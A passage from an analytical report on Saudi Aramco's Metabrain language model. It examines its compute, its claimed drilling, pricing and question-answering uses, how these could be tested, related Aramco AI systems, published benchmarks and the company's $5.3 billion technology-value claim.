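Who operates the computers may matter more than who the legal owner is. In September 2024 Al-Khowaiter presented the partnership with Groq as a way to serve the models Aramco was building. If Metabrain runs on equipment from that partnership and Humain now operates it, Aramco depends on a company it does not control to handle some of its most sensitive records. That would weaken Aramco's original argument for having its own model, unless the contract keeps the data separate.

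Humain could also remove the shortage of computing power. Arab News reports that it plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, enough to run well over a million H100s, and that Aramco expects to use Humain's infrastructure for industrial AI. Ten thousand of those chips could train the dense trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in about a year. Arab News' *Aramco’s AI drives half of its $5.3bn in technology value* (2026) reports that Al-Khowaiter, again at Adopt AI in December 2026, discussed the partnership as a way to bring advanced computing into industrial applications.

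## Judging its use in drilling, reservoirs and plants

Aramco has described three main uses for Metabrain: recommending wells, forecasting the prices of refined products, and answering employees' technical questions. No known published test measures how well it does any of them. Aramco's executives have given figures for time saved and money gained, but these cover all of the company's language models or all of its technology.

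### The three uses

In his launch speech, Nasser said Metabrain was already helping to analyse drilling plans, geological data, and past drilling times and costs, and to recommend well options. The output is presumably a ranked list of options with reasons. Nasser didn't mention production forecasts, so the model may only have compared ways to drill a well whose location engineers had already chosen.

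To test this use fairly, Aramco could randomly assign planned wells to teams with and without Metabrain, then compare drilling time, cost and output. The test would have to be large, because drilling times vary for many reasons unrelated to planning. If their standard deviation were 25% of the average, reliably detecting a 5% improvement would take about 400 wells in each group. A cheaper test would have the model rank the options for wells Aramco has already drilled. That only works if the model was never given those wells' results, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on the company's archive.

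In March 2024, Nasser said Metabrain "will have the capability" to provide precise price forecasts for refined products, and Aramco is not known to have announced since then that it does. The inputs would be past prices, fuel stocks, refinery outages and news. A language model could pick out the events that matter from the news, but a numerical forecasting model should produce the price, preferably with a range. Aramco could easily test the forecasts by recording each one in advance and comparing their average error with that of the futures market. A model that misses by $6 a barrel adds little if futures prices miss by $5. Wartime disruptions have provided hard cases for such a test, and Martin (2026), in *Aramco says technology delivered $5 billion in value last year*, described the company using AI and other tools to adapt to them.

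The third use, answering questions from archive documents and citing them, suits a language model best. Experts could grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. They should count dangerous errors separately, because a high average score could hide a few of them. Lu's examples are an invented procedure for a blowout preventer (the valves that seal a well when control is lost) and a misquoted rule for handling hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas.

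This is also the only use with anything like usage figures. Al-Khowaiter said the language models behind those millions of daily requests save an estimated hundreds of thousands of working hours a year, Waters reported from LEAP 2026. If that means 3 million requests a day and 500,000 hours a year, each request saves about 1.6 seconds. Even 2 million requests a day and a million hours a year would give only about 5 seconds. Most of the requests probably come from other software rather than people. Spread over 50,000 employees, 500,000 hours is 10 hours each per year, or about 12 minutes a week, which is believable but modest.

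Walt reported a more concrete gain. Language models trained on years of auditing could now generate oil-well audits from field notes within a day, instead of the weeks they used to take. Walt did not name the model or report how long engineers spent checking the drafts. Such savings can be measured properly. Lu cites a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, which found that automatic processing of daily drilling-mud reports cut engineers' processing time by 99% and supported the figure with time-and-motion studies.

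### One well recommendation, step by step

Suppose Aramco wants another well in an old field and is choosing between two designs, a short well A and a longer well B.

The system first collects the records of neighbouring wells. A language model with a search tool can find the reports that mention stuck pipe or lost drilling mud, summarise them, and copy times and costs into a table. It does this less well with old paper records. In a study by Ma and colleagues that Lu cites, language models extracted the location and depth of abandoned American wells from 160 documents. They got everything right in clean text files but only about 70% in scanned images. An archive that goes back 90 years presumably contains many scans.

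Next, someone has to work out how long each design usually takes to drill. A language model can write the database query, but ordinary software should do the arithmetic. Geologists use specialised programs to build a three-dimensional model of the rock from seismic recordings and measurements in earlier wells. A language model can summarise earlier interpretations of the same rock but cannot replace the three-dimensional model.

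Forecasting production takes a reservoir simulator. This program divides the rock into a grid of cells and calculates how oil, water and gas move between neighbouring cells, one time step after another, for decades of production. In its simplest form, the calculation uses Darcy's law:

flow = permeability × area × pressure difference ÷ (viscosity × distance)

Permeability measures how easily fluid passes through the rock. The simulator also makes sure that no fluid appears or vanishes between steps. A language model does not make this check, so it can produce a plausible production curve that breaks the laws of physics. It can still help run the simulator, whose input files can exceed 100,000 lines of text, according to Lu. Lu cites a 2026 report that a small language model at ONGC, India's state oil company, ran well simulators for more than 600 wells and 370 tubing scenarios, cutting months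 of work to hours.

Separate engineering software then checks the pressures in the hole and the strength of the steel casing, and the planners can compare the two designs. The following numbers are invented, though the rig cost falls within Lu's range of $200,000 to $1 million a day.

| | Well A | Well B |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling time | 40 days | 55 days |
| Rig cost at $300,000 a day | $12 million | $16.5 million |
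| Forecast production | 2 million barrels | 2.4 million barrels |
| Income at $40 a barrel, after running costs | $80 million | $96 million |
| Income minus rig cost | $68 million | $79.5 million |

B looks $11.5 million better than A. A would become the better choice if drilling B took about 93 days, 70% longer than planned, or if B produced just over 12% less oil than forecast. The language model mostly helps estimate the drilling time, but the choice depends much more on the production forecast. A good well is therefore weak evidence for Metabrain unless Aramco discloses which system supplied each number.

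Language models may be able to do some of the forecasting. *Enhancing Large Language Models with In-Context Learning for Reservoir Management Tasks* (2025) tested this by putting simulation results for a standard test reservoir into a model's prompt, without changing the model's parameters. The model then forecast pressures, oil saturation and production rates, and chose the position of a new well. Numerical simulation supplied both the examples and the check on the results. A model like this might become a quick way to screen hundreds of candidate wells before simulating the best few.

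### Aramco's other systems

Several of Aramco's other AI systems are easy to confuse with Metabrain. In the launch speech, Nasser described GigaPOWERS, the company's reservoir simulator, as one of the digital tools already used in its operations, and later introduced Metabrain as an example of continued innovation. The week before, Aramco had announced a large upward revision of the gas reserves at its Jafurah field. Nasser credited machine learning and data from GigaPOWERS for the revision, but did not credit Metabrain. He also described algorithms that predict when equipment needs maintenance, and gave the old Abqaiq oil-processing plant as an example.

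It is unclear whether Ariva, a talking avatar that Walt saw in Dhahran in June 2024, runs on Metabrain. When an engineer asked how to increase drilling speeds, Ariva immediately listed the adjustments to make and the precise results to expect. Walt wrote in the same article that Metabrain can predict drilling speeds, but did not connect it to Ariva, and Nasser's launch speech does not mention Ariva. Metabrain could have been writing the replies while a numerical model supplied the figures, or Ariva could have been a separate system.

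The demonstration would be weak evidence in any case. Aramco presumably chose the question, and Walt doesn't report that anyone tried Ariva's advice on a real well. Al-Khowaiter told Walt, "We know exactly what the geology will be", but nobody can know that before drilling. The rock between existing wells is uncertain, so reservoir engineers often simulate many versions of the same field.

Plant Metabrain is a separate model from the Metabrain language model. Al-Khowaiter introduced it in February 2025 as a "time series transformer", according to Oil Review Middle East's *How Aramco is driving AI on an industrial scale* (2025). Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models, but this one learns from sequences of sensor readings instead of text. Al-Khowaiter said that it would anticipate demand, predict product quality and maximise production, in real time and with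 little input from users. A plant could test it by following its recommendations in randomly chosen weeks and comparing energy use and output with the other weeks. No such results are known, and good results would not show that the language model works.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Link to Metabrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaPOWERS | A model of the rock and its fluids | Forecasts of pressure and flow | Nasser described it separately |
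| Predictive maintenance | Data from equipment | Warnings that a machine needs attention | Nasser described it separately |
| Ariva | Engineers' questions | Drilling advice with figures | Not known |
| Plant Metabrain | Sensor readings over time | Predictions and advice for plant operators | Shares the name but is a separate model |

### Published tests

OnePetro, the oil industry's main technical library, is the obvious place for Aramco's engineers to publish a test of Metabrain. Lu's survey has 296 references and draws partly on OnePetro, but it relies on company announcements for Metabrain. The closest work it lists is a 2024 paper by Tharayil and colleagues on a language model that lets engineers use company software in plain language. Lu lists Aramco's user logs as the data in a table but describes the work as Chevron-funded in the text, so it is unclear whose system it was.

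Aramco's staff publish on AI. A Society of Petroleum Engineers conference programme (SPE, 2025) lists a paper on forecasting production with neural networks that staff of Saudi Aramco and its American arm co-wrote.

The best evidence from Aramco and its partners concerns EnergyLLM, the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 that beat GPT-4o in a double-blind test. JPT reports that Aramco Americas paid for the model and SPE supplied training material from OnePetro. The partners signed the contract in October 2024 and had a first version by January 2025. Lu says the model's lead over GPT-4o was statistically significant. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but it could still be small.

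SPE also let its members compare EnergyLLM with the original Llama 3.3 in eight disciplines. This is a better test of specialised training because only the training differs between the two models. EnergyLLM could not yet cite its sources, and SPE's president, Olivier Houzé, said that a useful product would also need retrieval. SPE now licenses the model to companies as EnRG-LLM, according to its *Powering the Energy Industry with AI*.

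None of this measures Metabrain, which Aramco says it trained on its own records, not on published papers. But it does show that Aramco can fund a model and have experts test it blind. Aramco could test Metabrain the same way and publish the scores without the questions.

Researchers working with ADNOC tested general models instead. For *Assessing the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Oil and Gas Industry* (2025), Castanedo, Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote a set of multiple-choice questions covering the whole industry, from production to refining, and a set of open-ended questions, whose answers they graded for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o. The 70-billion-parameter version did very well for its size, which supports Aramco's choice of that size for daily use. All of the models had notable gaps in knowledge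 and reasoning, and the researchers concluded that the industry needs specialised models.

That conclusion may already be out of date. General models are now much stronger than GPT-4o and the Llama 3 series, so beating GPT-4o in 2025 is weak evidence that a specialised model is worth having now. Connecting a newer general model to Aramco's archive might work just as well. In SPE paper 224128, Elyas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared retrieval with fine-tuning for questions about drilling. According to Lu, they found that a retrieval system matched a fine-tuned model at a fraction of the training cost.

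### How Lu's survey rates Metabrain

Lu found that companies are deploying petroleum AI faster than researchers are publishing on it, and that tests are scarce. Claims of faster drilling or less lost time often come without a blind comparison group. The only open benchmark Lu found for petroleum language models is FormationEval, a set of 505 multiple-choice questions from January 2026. Aramco could run Metabrain on it in an afternoon without exposing any company data. The score would measure the model's understanding of petroleum geology, but not its knowledge of Aramco's fields.

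Despite this shortage of evidence, Lu gives Metabrain one of the highest ratings in the survey. Lu's scale has five levels: general question-answering, document search, specialised models, agents that use tools, and systems that improve themselves. The survey's catalogue puts Metabrain between the fourth and fifth levels, and a diagram shows it as an example of the fifth. EnergyLLM, which has a published blind test, is only at the third.

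The rating seems to reflect Aramco's ambitions. No known Aramco publication shows Metabrain running simulators by itself or learning from its own mistakes. Lu calls the fifth level "aspirational" and notes in the catalogue that Metabrain's technical roadmap is not fully public. The third level would be more reasonable on the public evidence, though even that rating relies on Aramco's own account of the training.

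### The $5.3 billion

Aramco's strongest evidence that its technology works is a financial measure it calls Technology Realized Value. In December 2026, Al-Khowaiter put the 2025 total at about $5.3 billion, nearly half of it from AI. Arab News and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Generates $5.3 Billion in Value from its Technologies* (2026) both reported the figure. Libnanews' *Aramco et l'IA* (2026) put the AI share at $2.6 billion and reported that Aramco attributes most of the total to avoided spending, not new sales.

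Other totals have also been published. *أرامكو تدخل "هيوماين" بخبرة سبقت طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, puts the benefits of Aramco's AI at more than 16.5 billion riyals ($4.4 billion) over two years, which would fit $2.6 billion in 2025 and about $1.8 billion the year before. Waters, in *Aramco highlights its AI leadership at World Economic Forum*, reports over $6 billion from investments in both AI and "human capital", a broader category, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

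Aramco does not appear to have published a detailed definition of Technology Realized Value, a baseline for it or any outside assurance. Aramco's annual report does not include the measure among its key metrics for 2025. Free cash flow is also not a standard accounting measure, but the report refers readers to a definition of it and a reconciliation with the accounts.

The baseline matters because avoided costs never appear in the accounts. Suppose an AI system warns that a compressor is about to fail, and Aramco repairs it for $1 million instead of losing $20 million of production. Compared with having no warning at all, the system saved $19 million. But if an older alarm would have caught half of such failures, the average saving is $9.5 million. An auditor can confirm the repair bill but not the choice of baseline. It is also unclear whether Aramco subtracts the cost of the AI itself from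 the savings.

Outsiders cannot look for the benefit in Aramco's profits either. The average price Aramco received for its crude oil fell by $11 a barrel in 2025, or roughly $40 billion over a year's production. A drop that large would hide a gain of $2.6 billion from AI.

Aramco can reply that it is counting results from many AI uses already in operation, not promising future ones. Al-Eqtisadiah notes that the company was testing AI in oil fields and gas plants years before generative models became widespread, and Waters's report from LEAP 2026 mentions exploration, maintenance and cybersecurity, among other uses. Such long and varied use makes a benefit in the billions quite plausible for a company that spends about $50 billion a year on capital projects alone. But it also makes Metabrain less likely to account for much of that benefit, since it is one system among many and newer than most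 of them. Several systems may also contribute to the same saving, as in the choice between wells A and B, in which case Aramco would need a rule for dividing the credit.

The $2.6 billion is not broken down by system, but the language models' share can be roughly estimated from the 500,000 hours that Al-Khowaiter says they save. At a generous $100 an hour, those hours are worth $50 million, about 2% of the total. The models could be worth far more if they also help engineers choose better wells or avoid accidents, but Aramco is not known to have put a figure on that.
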